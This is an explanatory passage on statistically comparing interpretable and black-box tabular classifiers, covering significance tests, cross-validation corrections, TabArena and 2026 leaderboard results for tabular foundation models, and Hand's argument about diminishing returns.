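Roth compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets, using six common metrics. On 31% of the datasets, the better model depended on the metric, so someone who chooses the metric after seeing the results can often decide which model wins. Where the costs of errors are known, as in Scania's scoring rule, total cost is the obvious metric.

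The limit on the interpretable model's size can matter just as much. On WBC, the long hyperblock model was more accurate than the random forest and the simplified one was slightly less accurate, so which model type comes out ahead depends on how many conditions a reader can be expected to follow. Billa and colleagues measure the size of trees by their number of leaves and the size of linear models by their number of features, but see no objective way to compare sizes between the two families. A sensible protocol would therefore set a separate limit for each family, such as ten leaves or five features, and apply it in every fold.

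### How many errors make a difference?

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on the 150 Iris flowers. If its true error rate is e, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − e)^150, which is about 5% when e is 2%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

For a model with accuracy a on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

The random forest's accuracy on the 683 WBC samples was 96.91%, with a margin of error of 1.3 points either way. The resulting interval, 95.6% to 98.2%, includes the accuracies of six of the eight models that Snyder and colleagues compared.

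If two models classify the same cases, the McNemar test is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. It ignores every case that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of cases that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

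p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c), where m is the smaller of b and c.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n, and p is 1 when b = c. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. If two classifiers disagree on five cases and the same one is right each time, p = 2/32 = 0.0625. With six such cases, p = 2/64 = 0.031, so a classifier must lead by at least six cases for the difference to be significant.

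| Dataset | True error rate still plausible after a perfect test | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2.0% | 4.0 points |
| Seeds | 1.4% | 2.9 points |
| WBC | 0.4% | 0.9 points |

So in the exact test, a perfect Iris model does not significantly beat one with five errors, but the case is borderline. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too conservative and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half its probability. When all five disagreements favor the same model, this version gives p = 0.031, which is significant. Because the conclusion depends on the version of the test, it is weak support for either model.

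Usually each model correctly classifies some cases that the other gets wrong, and then the lead has to be larger to be statistically significant. On WBC, the random forest made about 21 errors and the earlier hyperblocks about 15. If the forest misclassified all 15 of the samples that the hyperblocks did, the disagreements split 6 to 0 and p is 0.031. If the two models shared ten errors, the split is 11 to 5 and p is 0.21. If they shared none, it is 21 to 15 and p is about 0.4. Accuracy figures alone don't show how many errors the models shared, so researchers should publish each model's prediction for every case.

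### Folds that share training data

These calculations treat the test results as independent, but cross-validation makes them partly dependent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two models share eight ninths of their training cases, so an unusual group of cases can affect most of the folds. The usual formulas therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction. Let d be the average difference in accuracy between two models over k folds, and s the standard deviation of the differences. The corrected statistic is

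t = d / (s × √(1/k + n_test/n_train)).

The ordinary t-test formula has only 1/k under the root. Suppose one model leads by 1.0 point on average over ten folds, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The ordinary t is 2.43, above the threshold of 2.26 for ten folds, but the corrected t is only 1.67. The correction matters even more when the cross-validation is repeated ten times, because the ordinary formula then treats the 100 results as independent, although they all come from the same 683 samples.

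Roth tested such formulas by holding back half of each table as a reference. Ordinary "95%" intervals from five-fold cross-validation contained the reference AUC only about 55% of the time. In a second comparison, intervals with Nadeau and Bengio's correction contained it about 76% of the time. An interval that uses the standard deviation of the folds without dividing by √k did best, at 87%. Part of the shortfall must arise because the reference half is also a limited sample. But Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, also report that ordinary intervals miss the true value two to three times as often as they should in difficult cases. They propose wider intervals based on a form of nested cross-validation.

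### Testing across datasets

A general claim that interpretable models lose accuracy needs evidence from many datasets. The standard advice, from a 2006 article by Janez Demšar, is to treat each dataset as one observation and compare two models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences in accuracy by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of each model's wins. Suppose the black box leads on five datasets by 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 points, and trails on a sixth by 0.3. Its loss has rank 2, and the ranks of its wins add up to 19. The p-value is 0.094, so the lead is not significant at the 0.05 level.

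With only four datasets, the smallest possible p-value in this test is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so Iris, Seeds, WBC and APS cannot produce a significant result, however large the differences. Reaching significance requires at least six datasets.

The Friedman test compares three or more models. It ranks them on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test finds which pairs differ. With k models and N datasets, two average ranks must differ by at least

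q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q is 2.34 for three models. With four datasets this is 1.66, although average ranks can only run from 1 to 3. With the 51 datasets in TabArena it is 0.46. Erickson and colleagues use both tests. Their weakness is that a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of ten.

Researchers who run many tests also need to correct for the number of tests. Sharma tested five kinds of leakage on eight tables, first averaging the results within each table so that repeated splits didn't count as separate evidence. One kind raised AUC on all eight tables, for which a one-sided test gives a p-value of 1/256, or 0.0039. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, which gives 0.0195.

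### When is a gap too small to matter?

A non-significant result does not show that two models are equally accurate, because the test may have had too few cases to detect a difference. To support a claim of "no meaningful gap", researchers can define a range of practical equivalence in advance, for example one percentage point either way. They can then use a Bayesian analysis to calculate the probability that the true gap lies inside this range.

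Suppose the average gap over ten folds is 0.3 points. If the gap's standard deviation across folds is 1 point, the probability that the true gap is within one point of zero is 91%, using Nadeau and Bengio's correction and assuming no prior preference for either model. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the probability is only 50%. Neither result would be significant in an ordinary test, but only the first is reasonable evidence that the models are practically equivalent.

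Roth used this method to judge leakage. Before the analysis, Roth chose to count any effect within 0.02 AUC of zero as negligible. For rescaling and similar errors, the estimated effect was −0.002, with a 94% interval from −0.018 to 0.013. The whole interval lies inside the negligible range, so Roth could conclude that the effect is negligible. For errors that involve choosing a model by its test results, the interval ran from −0.010 to 0.022, which extends slightly beyond the range, so the analysis was inconclusive.

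Small datasets rarely have enough samples to support such a conclusion. If two models disagree on 20 of the 683 WBC samples and each is right on 10 of them, the observed accuracy gap is zero, but its 95% margin of error is still about 1.3 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take more than 1,100 samples at the same rate of disagreement. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) advises choosing a complex model only if its gain is "both significant and relevant". Practical equivalence gives "relevant" a definite meaning, although someone still has to decide how large a gap would be relevant.

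### Familiar datasets and interested authors

Researchers have tested so many methods on Iris that some excellent scores are probably due to luck. Suppose 20 models each have a true error rate of 4%, and each is tested on its own 150 flowers. The chance that at least one makes two errors or fewer, and so appears at least 98.7% accurate, is about 70%. The effect would be smaller if the models were all tested on the same 150 flowers, because they would share many errors. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions that found reusing test sets did little harm.

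Recent benchmarks have mostly dropped such datasets. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51. They require at least 500 training cases, which excludes Iris, Seeds and WBC, since three-fold cross-validation leaves WBC with only about 455. Of the 142 datasets that were too small and whose publication date they could find, only four appeared after 2010, and many seem to come from textbooks or tutorials. TabArena includes the APS dataset but merges its training and test files and scores models by AUC, so its results are not comparable with the costs from Scania's challenge.

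The curators also found that studies often used different versions of a dataset under the same name, with different features or even different classes to predict. Tschalzev and colleagues found three datasets in a popular benchmark with features that give away the answer, in addition to those that other researchers had already reported. They also criticise how TabZilla's designers chose its 36 tables from a set of 196. The designers wanted tables on which models differ, and they judged this from their own results with poorly tuned models. A benchmark chosen this way will tend to exaggerate any accuracy gap.

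Random splits can be unrealistic too. *Beyond IID* argues that the split should match the intended use, so a model meant for future cases should be tested on cases later than those in its training data. On WBC, testing on the last batches of samples would give a better idea of how a model performs on future patients than random folds do. On 14 tables with genuine dates, Roth found that random folds overstated AUC by 0.023 on average.

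*TabSTAR* (2025) warns that a tabular foundation model may already have seen the test data during pretraining. No train/test split can solve this problem. One such model, CM2, was pretrained on more than 2,000 public tables. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites independent audits that found overlap between training and test data in widely used tabular benchmarks.

Authors may also favour their own methods, often without intending to. They know how to tune those methods and may stop looking for errors once the results look right. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) concludes that the paper introducing TabPFN v2 made the model look better than independent studies support. Research on interpretable models has the same conflict of interest. Kovalerchuk's group tested its own methods, IVLC and hyperblocks, and Rudin, who campaigns against black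 boxes, helped develop SLIM, GOSDT and FasterRisk. TabArena is not entirely neutral either, since Frank Hutter is an author of both TabArena and TabPFN. But its team publishes the code, the predictions and notes on each dataset, so others can check the results.

### Comparing models when costs are unknown

A fair metric should reflect the costs of different errors, but those costs are often unknown or change over time. David Hand argued that this uncertainty outweighs small differences between classifiers. Replying to Hand in *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) recommends cost curves, which he developed with Chris Drummond. A cost curve shows a classifier's expected cost for every possible combination of error costs and class frequencies.

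The horizontal axis combines these unknowns into one number between 0 and 1. For the trucks it is

x = (share of faults × cost of a miss) / (share of faults × cost of a miss + share of other trucks × cost of a false alarm).

The vertical axis shows the expected cost, scaled so that being wrong about every truck costs 1:

cost = miss rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x).

This is a straight line, so the ranking of two classifiers can change at most once as x varies. On the APS test file, the linear classifier by Syed and colleagues missed 8.0% of the faults and raised false alarms on 3.3% of the other trucks. The random forest by Rafsunjani and colleagues missed 2.4% and raised false alarms on 4.9%. Their lines cross at x = 0.22, where a missed fault costs 12 times as much as a false alarm, and the forest costs less than the linear classifier only above that ratio. At Scania's ratio of 50,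 x is 0.55 and the forest is clearly better. Below a ratio of 1.5, never flagging a truck would cost less than using either model.

Holte's example compares a one-level decision tree, which uses a single feature, with a full tree on Japanese credit records. The full tree has a lower expected cost when x is below about 0.45, and the one-level tree has a lower expected cost above that. Confidence intervals for the difference between two curves show where one classifier is significantly better. The method assumes that the error rates within each class stay the same, and Holte acknowledges that it can't handle changes in the cases themselves, such as a new truck model that fails in a different way.

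## What do large benchmarks find?

Large benchmarks find a modest average gap in accuracy between the best interpretable models and the best black boxes, though the gap is probably large on a few tables. The ranking of the models is a poor guide to the size of the gap. Since 2025, tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box, have also clearly outperformed the older ones. Measuring the gap requires testing interpretable models and black boxes on the same cases, which only some of the benchmarks do.

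### Additive models against common rivals

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used models on twenty tables. They used cross-validation and searched extensively for good settings, which took 68,500 model runs, or about 245 for each model on each table. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data, and they call the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate a misconception.

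Under a strict trade-off, a readable model would always be less accurate, so a few tables on which a GAM ties with the best black box are enough to refute it. Rejecting a strict trade-off is therefore compatible with a small average lead for the black boxes. A clear strength of the design is that it compares seven models on each side. Picking the best of several models after seeing the test results overstates the winner's accuracy, and with equal numbers of models it does so about equally for both sides.

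The "commonly used" models in such a comparison may also include interpretable ones. An earlier, smaller study from the same line of work, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five GAMs with six other models: a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees, a neural network, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The last two are themselves interpretable, so outperforming them is not evidence about the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

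*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews published comparisons from 143 papers, covering 430 datasets. Burning Cost (2026), a site about insurance pricing, reports that the papers date from 1998 to 2024 and come from environmental science, engineering and health research. It also reports that the review found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GAMs and neural networks by 2024.

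This is weaker evidence than the number of datasets suggests. According to Burning Cost, the median network in the review had only 21 parameters, so the typical black-box model was very small. A network with eight features and a single layer of two units has 21 parameters, while the modest network for WBC described earlier has 3,101. Most of the variation in the results also came from differences between the papers, as one would expect when each team tunes its models in its own way. The main measure, the ratio of the two models' typical errors, applies to predicted numbers such as pollution levels, not predicted classes.

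### Interpretable models against one another

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far, with sixteen methods on 216 real tables. On 137 of the tables the task is to predict a number (regression), and on the other 79 it is to choose between two classes. Seven methods took part in classification:

- logistic regression;
- ordinary greedy decision trees, at most six questions deep;
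- GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree;
- the EBM;
- IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with a neural network;
- k-nearest neighbours;
- naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class.

In each of four folds, the researchers used half the cases for training, a quarter for choosing among up to 50 settings and a quarter for testing. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the model catches):

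F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 does not count true negatives, so it is much stricter than accuracy when one class is rare. The winning entry in Scania's challenge caught 366 of 375 faults and raised 542 false alarms. Its accuracy was 96.56%, but its F1 was only 0.57.

In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly. The scores of the other five methods overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. They then tested whether a table's properties, such as its size, number of features or class overlap, could predict which method would do best on it. These predictions worked fairly well in regression but almost always failed in classification. The only visible pattern in classification was that logistic regression did relatively better, and ordinary trees relatively worse, when a single feature separated the classes well.

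This study cannot measure the accuracy gap because it did not test random forests, boosted ensembles or ordinary neural networks. It still matters for studies that do, because the gap depends on the best interpretable model for each table, and nobody can reliably predict which model that will be. A benchmark with only one or two interpretable models will therefore tend to overstate the gap. For the same reason, an analyst who wants an interpretable classifier should try several model families.

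The study also shows how easily one model can beat another when less effort goes into setting up the other. The team that introduced IGANN had reported that IGANN could outperform the EBM, especially on small tables. Billa and colleagues attribute their different result to the earlier comparison's settings, which did not allow the EBM any pair terms.

Short models took longer to train. GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree, and IGANN took even longer. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than the ordinary trees and predicted almost as well. Because the trees differed in size, this result doesn't show which algorithm finds the better tree of a given size. It therefore need not conflict with the comparisons cited earlier, in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one or two points on average.

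Some evidence points to a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among readable models. Obster found this pattern in bicycle traffic data from four cities. Billa and colleagues found something similar in regression, where the EBM ranked first and plain linear models finished near the bottom. The exception was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Its performance did not differ significantly from the EBM's, although a person can work out its predictions by hand. This trade-off is separate from the accuracy gap between readable and black-box models, because the simplest score may be less accurate than an EBM even if the EBM is no less accurate than a random forest.

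### How a tabular foundation model predicts

Most of the studies above compare readable models with random forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. The strongest rivals are now tabular foundation models. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* dates the first, TabPFN, to 2022 and describes it as a clumsy proof of concept for small data. Version 2 made the approach a serious contender in early 2025, a few months after Kruschel and colleagues posted their results in September 2024.

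An ordinary algorithm starts afresh on each table. It adjusts a model's weights or questions until they fit the training cases, and then applies the finished model to new ones. TabPFN does the slow part of its learning only once, before it meets the user's data:

1. A program generates an artificial table. It invents a random process in which some columns influence others, adds noise and turns one column into classes.
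2. The network receives most of the rows with their classes and the remaining rows without them, and predicts the missing classes.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the correct classes more probable.
4. The cycle repeats with a new table from a new process. For TabPFN version 2, there were roughly 100 million such tables.

In symbols, the training minimises the average of

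−log q(y | x, D)

over all the artificial tables, where D is the set of rows with known classes, x is a row whose class is hidden, y is its true class and q is the probability that the network gives to y. The network can't reduce this average by memorising any one table, because it will never see that table again. It has to acquire a general procedure for getting from D and x to a good prediction.

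On WBC, a user would then give the network about 615 samples with their diagnoses and 68 without. The network processes all these rows together in one pass, without changing its weights, and produces a probability of malignancy for each of the 68. This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

The part of the network that lets rows affect one another is called attention. For a new row, the network computes a relevance score s for every training row and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

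weight of row i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)).

Suppose three training samples have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first and third are malignant and the second is benign, a simple weighted vote gives a 76% chance of malignancy. This resembles k-nearest neighbours, except that the network has learned what makes two rows relevant to each other. A real network repeats the operation through many layers, and it combines long lists of numbers that describe each row rather than the classes themselves.

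TabPFN version 2 applies attention between the features in each row and between the rows for each feature, which takes a lot of computation when a table has many rows. TabICL, a later model, first compresses each row into a single list of numbers and then compares only those lists. Erickson and colleagues give the resulting limits as 10,000 training rows for TabPFN version 2 and 100,000 for TabICL, with at most 500 features for either.

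A tabular foundation model is even harder to interpret than a random forest. A reader can at least print the forest's trees, but the foundation model produces no rule for a particular dataset, because its weights are the same for all of them. Each prediction depends on those weights and on every training row.

### Where an EBM stands on TabArena

TabArena is the best current source for the accuracy gap because Erickson and colleagues tested an EBM and a linear model alongside the black boxes, with the same splits and the same tuning budget of 200 random settings. It covers 51 datasets, which *Position* (2026) divides into 30 binary classification, 8 multiclass classification and 13 regression tasks. About a quarter of the overall result therefore comes from regression.

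The main ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model "wins" against another on a table if its error is lower, and the ratings summarise the wins. The expected share of wins for model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of wins and a lead of 400 points to 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

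Like other rankings, Elo ignores the size of each lead. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", which measures how far a model's error lies above the lowest error that any model achieved on the same table:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error × 100%.

They average this over the 51 tables. For tables with two classes, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

The table below combines the original 2025 results with the June 2026 leaderboard, which Codesota, a benchmark-tracking site, reproduces on its *Tabular Machine Learning* page. Every entry except TabPFN-3 is an ensemble of tuned versions of a single model.

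| Model | Elo, 2025 | Improvability, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 | Expected wins against the EBM, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (default settings) | – | – | 1,673 | 91% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,513 | 80% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,433 | 72% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% | 1,417 | 70% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 9.1% | 1,375 | 64% |
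| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 14.9% | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | – | – | 962 | 14% |

The EBM, a readable model, ranks slightly above the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability in 2001. In the 2025 results, even an EBM with default settings had almost the same rating as the ensemble of tuned forests (1,202 against 1,201), although its improvability was slightly worse (16.0% against 14.9%). Researchers who use a random forest as their only black box, as many do, could easily conclude that there is no gap.

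The EBM does less well than the remaining black boxes, and improvability gives an idea of how much. Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on some table, so its error is 0.100. An improvability of 14.4% means that the lowest error on that table is 14.4% lower, or 0.0856. A model with RealMLP's average improvability of 6.4% would then have an error of 0.0915, about 8.5% lower than the EBM's, and an AUC of about 0.909. For LightGBM, the AUC would be about 0.907. On a table of this difficulty, the EBM's average disadvantage is therefore slightly less than one point of AUC. These conversions are rough, because an average of percentages over 51 tables does not describe any single table.

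If classification errors fell in the same proportion, 23 errors on WBC would become 21. As the previous section showed, a difference of two errors in 683 samples is far from significant. A gap of this size can be consistent across dozens of tables and still be undetectable on any one small table.

The average may also hide a few large gaps. Elo rating and improvability can rank models differently. CatBoost, for example, has a lower Elo rating than LightGBM but a better improvability. The disagreement is noticeable for the EBM. XGBoost with default settings (Elo 1,229, improvability 12.4%) and FastaiMLP, a plain neural network (1,250 and 13.7%), both had lower Elo ratings than the EBM but better improvability than its 14.4%. The EBM beat these models more often than not, but its average error was further from the lowest. This suggests that it keeps up on many tables and falls far behind on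 some. It had the lowest error of all on one of the 51 tables.

Some features of the design make the EBM look better, or more readable, than it would be in use. Erickson and colleagues built every trained model as an average of eight versions, one for each inner fold, and the entries in the table also blend different settings. If the software averages the log-odds of several EBMs, the result is another GAM with averaged curves. If it averages their probabilities, no single set of curves describes the result exactly. Blending settings has little effect on the score, though. With tuning but no blending, the EBM had a rating of 1,236 and an improvability of 15.0%, while the leader, CatBoost, had 1,475 and 7.8%, so the gap in error is nearly the same as with blending.

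A more serious limitation is that TabArena does not cap model size. An EBM for its APS dataset, for example, can have up to 170 curves with coded names, plus heatmaps. The 2025 comparison also left out optimal trees, short risk scores, rule lists and hyperblock models. The EBM's result is therefore close to an upper limit for readable models, and anyone who needs a score that fits on an index card should expect a larger accuracy gap.

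### The leaderboard in 2026

Tabular foundation models hold the top four places for single models on the June 2026 leaderboard: TabPFN-3, TabPFN-2.6, RealTabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2. Three of these use default settings. The only entry above them is AutoGluon, a program that spends four hours combining many different models. Its rating of 1,695 is within the margin of error of TabPFN-3's.

The best single model led the EBM by 277 rating points in 2025 and by 401 in June 2026. At the 401-point gap, TabPFN-3 should beat the EBM on about ten tables out of eleven. The EBM has hardly changed, although ratings also shift a little when new models are added. The gap between black boxes has grown, and TabPFN-3 is now 240 points ahead of LightGBM, which is 161 ahead of the EBM. An organisation that uses LightGBM would gain more rating points by switching to TabPFN-3 than it would lose by switching to an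 EBM.

These ratings measure how often TabPFN-3 wins, but not by how much. A 401-point advantage could come from winning 91% of comparisons by very small margins. In the 2025 results, a 277-point advantage corresponded to about 8.5% less error, which gives a rough sense of scale, but the two measures are too loosely related to predict the error reduction for new models.

The linear model's rating of 962 is just below that of a random forest with default settings and 711 points below TabPFN-3's. The EBM, which replaces straight lines with curves and adds some pair terms, closes 310 points of that gap and still has parts that a person can inspect. So a large part of the gap between the weakest readable model and the strongest black boxes does not come from readability itself.

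Newer black boxes have appeared since June. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, which the consultancy AIMultiple updated in October 2026, compared 13 models on 19 tables, using five-fold cross-validation and identical splits. LimiX-2 came first with a rating of 1,503, and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,363, far ahead of TabPFN-3 at 961. More surprisingly, among the lower-rated models, logistic regression (554) finished ahead of XGBoost (527) and about 120 points behind LightGBM. On TabArena, by contrast, the tuned XGBoost ensemble is 413 points ahead of the linear model.

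Different tables could explain part of this disagreement, and different amounts of tuning could explain more. The ratings are also unreliable when the gaps are this large. On the usual scale, the 949-point difference between LimiX-2 and logistic regression implies about 236 wins for every loss, a ratio that can't be verified on 19 tables. It is safer to conclude only that LimiX-2 won nearly every time. The foundation models are at the top of both leaderboards, but the gap between a linear model and boosted trees depends heavily on how the comparison is set up.

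Independence is a concern here too. David Holzmüller is an author of both TabArena and RealMLP, the leader in 2025, and he also worked on TabICL. *Beyond IID* lists Prior Labs, the company behind recent versions of TabPFN, among its authors' institutions. The two teams' rankings agree, but neither team has a stake in the EBM, so both might overlook poor settings for it. Erickson and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the EBM's range of settings from its developers.

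### Tables with fewer than 1,000 rows

Iris, Seeds and WBC are too small for TabArena, whose tables all have at least about 750 rows. Codesota also reproduces a "small data" ranking that covers 36 of the 51 tables, but "small" means up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN-3 leads LightGBM by 253 points on these 36 tables, barely more than on all 51. The page lists no interpretable model in this ranking.

The BeyondArena benchmark has the best coverage of tables with fewer than 1,000 rows. *Beyond IID* selected 142 tables from 1,128 candidates and treated those with 100 to 1,000 rows as a separate category. It compared eleven models, three of them foundation models. The foundation models dominated on the smallest tables and, more generally, on tables with random splits. They did worse than boosted trees and conventional neural networks on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on "grouped" tasks, where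 all the test cases come from sources absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

The result for the smallest tables is relevant to WBC, which is in the same size range, and a lead that is invisible on one such table can become clear over many. But linear and logistic regression were the only readable models among the eleven. BeyondArena can therefore show that foundation models predict better than a weighted sum on very small tables, but not whether they predict better than an EBM, another kind of GAM or a good small tree.

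Kalelioğlu's smallest table has 435 rows, and the same restriction applies because logistic regression was again the only interpretable model. The large benchmarks therefore provide the least evidence on how foundation models compare with the better interpretable models on tables of a few hundred rows, which is the comparison that matters most for Iris, Seeds and WBC.

### Readable copies of foundation models

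If a foundation model such as TabPFN is more accurate than an EBM, distillation might transfer some of its advantage to a readable model. The analyst usually trains the readable model to reproduce the foundation model's predicted probabilities instead of the original classes. A sample with a predicted 60% chance of malignancy then has a different training target from one with a 99% chance, even though the original table labels both as malignant. The analyst can also invent new rows and use the foundation model to label them, which helps when real cases are scarce.

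If a readable copy of this kind replaces the original model, its own curves or questions make the predictions, so it is not a post-hoc explanation.

The natural measure of distillation's success is how much of the accuracy gap between an ordinary EBM and TabPFN it closes. If the ordinary EBM is right on 96.0% of cases, TabPFN on 97.0% and the distilled EBM on 96.6%, distillation has closed 60% of the gap. Jia and colleagues come closest to measuring this with TabDistill, on 79 tables small enough to be comparable with WBC. But TabDistill transfers only TabPFN's choice of feature combinations, and their ranking compares EBMs only with one another, so it doesn't show how much of TabPFN's lead remains.

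## Why is the gap often small, and when is it large?

The accuracy gap is often small because a simple model captures most of the pattern in a typical table, and noise makes the rest hard to learn. The gap grows when the classes depend on combinations of features, when the table has enough rows for a model to learn those combinations, and when the features are raw signals such as pixels. Researchers attribute small gaps to diminishing returns from added complexity, to the large number of models with nearly equal accuracy, or to noise in the labels. These explanations are compatible, but each fits some tables better than others.

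### Diminishing returns

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that the early, simple steps in building a model bring most of the accuracy. One of his examples predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose that every feature has a correlation t with the outcome and a correlation r with every other feature. The share of the outcome's variance that d features leave unexplained is

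V(d) = 1 − d·t² / (1 + (d − 1)·r).

If each feature's correlation with the outcome (t) and the correlation between any two features (r) are both 0.5, the first feature explains 0.25 of the variance in the outcome. The second, third and fourth add only 0.083, 0.042 and 0.025, because each new feature largely repeats the others. Even unlimited features of this kind would leave half the variance unexplained. If the features were uncorrelated, each would explain 0.25, and four would predict the outcome perfectly. On WBC, cell size and cell shape tend to rise together, which helps to explain why scores built from two or three features do about as well as models with all nine.

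Correlated features also make the exact weights less important. Hand shows that when features have the same spread, their plain average and any weighted average without negative weights have a correlation at least as high as the smallest row average in the table of correlations between features. For nine features that all have correlations of 0.8 with one another, that row average is (1 + 8 × 0.8)/9 = 0.82, so the two scores rank patients in much the same order. This result, which statisticians call the flat maximum effect, suggests why a score with small whole-number weights can predict almost as well as one with precise weights. The guarantee is weak when the features have little correlation, and it does not cover negative weights.

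In classification, each improvement also leaves less room for the next. Calling every WBC sample benign is wrong for 34.5% of them. Linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method from the same 1936 article as the Iris data, has an error of 3.8%. A later method can therefore gain 3.8 points at most, and less if some samples with identical scores have different diagnoses. The best method that Hand found in the literature had an error of 2.6%. The linear method thus achieved (34.5 − 3.8)/(34.5 − 2.6) = 96% of the improvement over the majority baseline. Hand calculated this share for ten randomly chosen datasets, including these five:

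| Dataset | Error of majority rule | Error of linear method | Lowest published error | Share of improvement | Ratio of linear to lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| WBC | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% | 1.5 |
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |

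Very small trees show the same pattern. Holte reports that a one-level tree, which uses a single feature, classifies 91.9% of the Iris flowers correctly, and a two-level tree 95.7%. The first level improves on the majority baseline by 58.6 points, and the second adds 3.8. In Holte's first published results for one-level trees, from 1993, they were only about three points less accurate than C4.5, a leading tree algorithm, on most of the tables he tried. The best two-level trees later beat C4.5 on four of 15 tables.

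However, returns do not always diminish. On four of those 15 tables, the second level added more accuracy than the first. On one, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.1% with one level and to 86.9% with two. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed a more extreme case from four features, each a weak signal mixed with errors that cancel when all four are added. One feature explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and four explain all of it. An analyst who added features one at a time might well stop before the fourth. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted that such cases are possible but replied that improvements usually shrink in real data.

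### A small difference or a large ratio?

Willi Sauerbrei pointed out to Hand that when two error rates are both low, one can be many times the other even though the difference between them is small. On the Segmentation dataset, the linear method achieves 91% of the possible improvement but makes almost six times as many errors as the best method.

Jerome Friedman, who introduced gradient-boosted trees, makes the same objection in *Comment* (2006). He notes that the linear method's error is at least 45% higher than the best method's on more than half of Hand's datasets. If a machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, whatever the error rate of the majority baseline. Friedman concedes that Hand's table overstates the accuracy of the best methods, because Hand picked each one after seeing the published results.

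Friedman also argues that error rates don't capture some of the advantages of flexible models. To classify a case correctly, a model only has to give the right class the highest probability. Suppose one model gives a truck a 1% chance of an air pressure fault and another gives it 10%. Both predict "no fault" at the usual threshold of 50%, but at the 2% threshold that Scania's costs imply, only the second would flag the truck for a check.

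Hand sees the disagreement as two views of the same facts. He accepts the ratio of error rates as a measure for reading zip codes, where the task hardly changes over time. Where the population shifts, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in error from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight shift could outweigh it.

Hand's evidence comes from customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear classifier and a decision tree to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on later customers in order of arrival. The tree had lower costs at first, but its lead faded from about the 40,000th customer. The bank could first have used either model around then, because it had to wait two years to learn whether the early customers would repay.

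This evidence comes from one bank and one pair of models. Both models are of readable types, so the experiment tests the effect of complexity, not opacity. Friedman adds that modern methods have settings that limit how closely they fit the training data, and an analyst who expects change can tighten them. Still, a test on random folds of old data would have missed the tree's decline. Unless the population is stable, a black box's lead of a point or less on such a test is weak evidence that it will be more accurate in use.

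### Many good models

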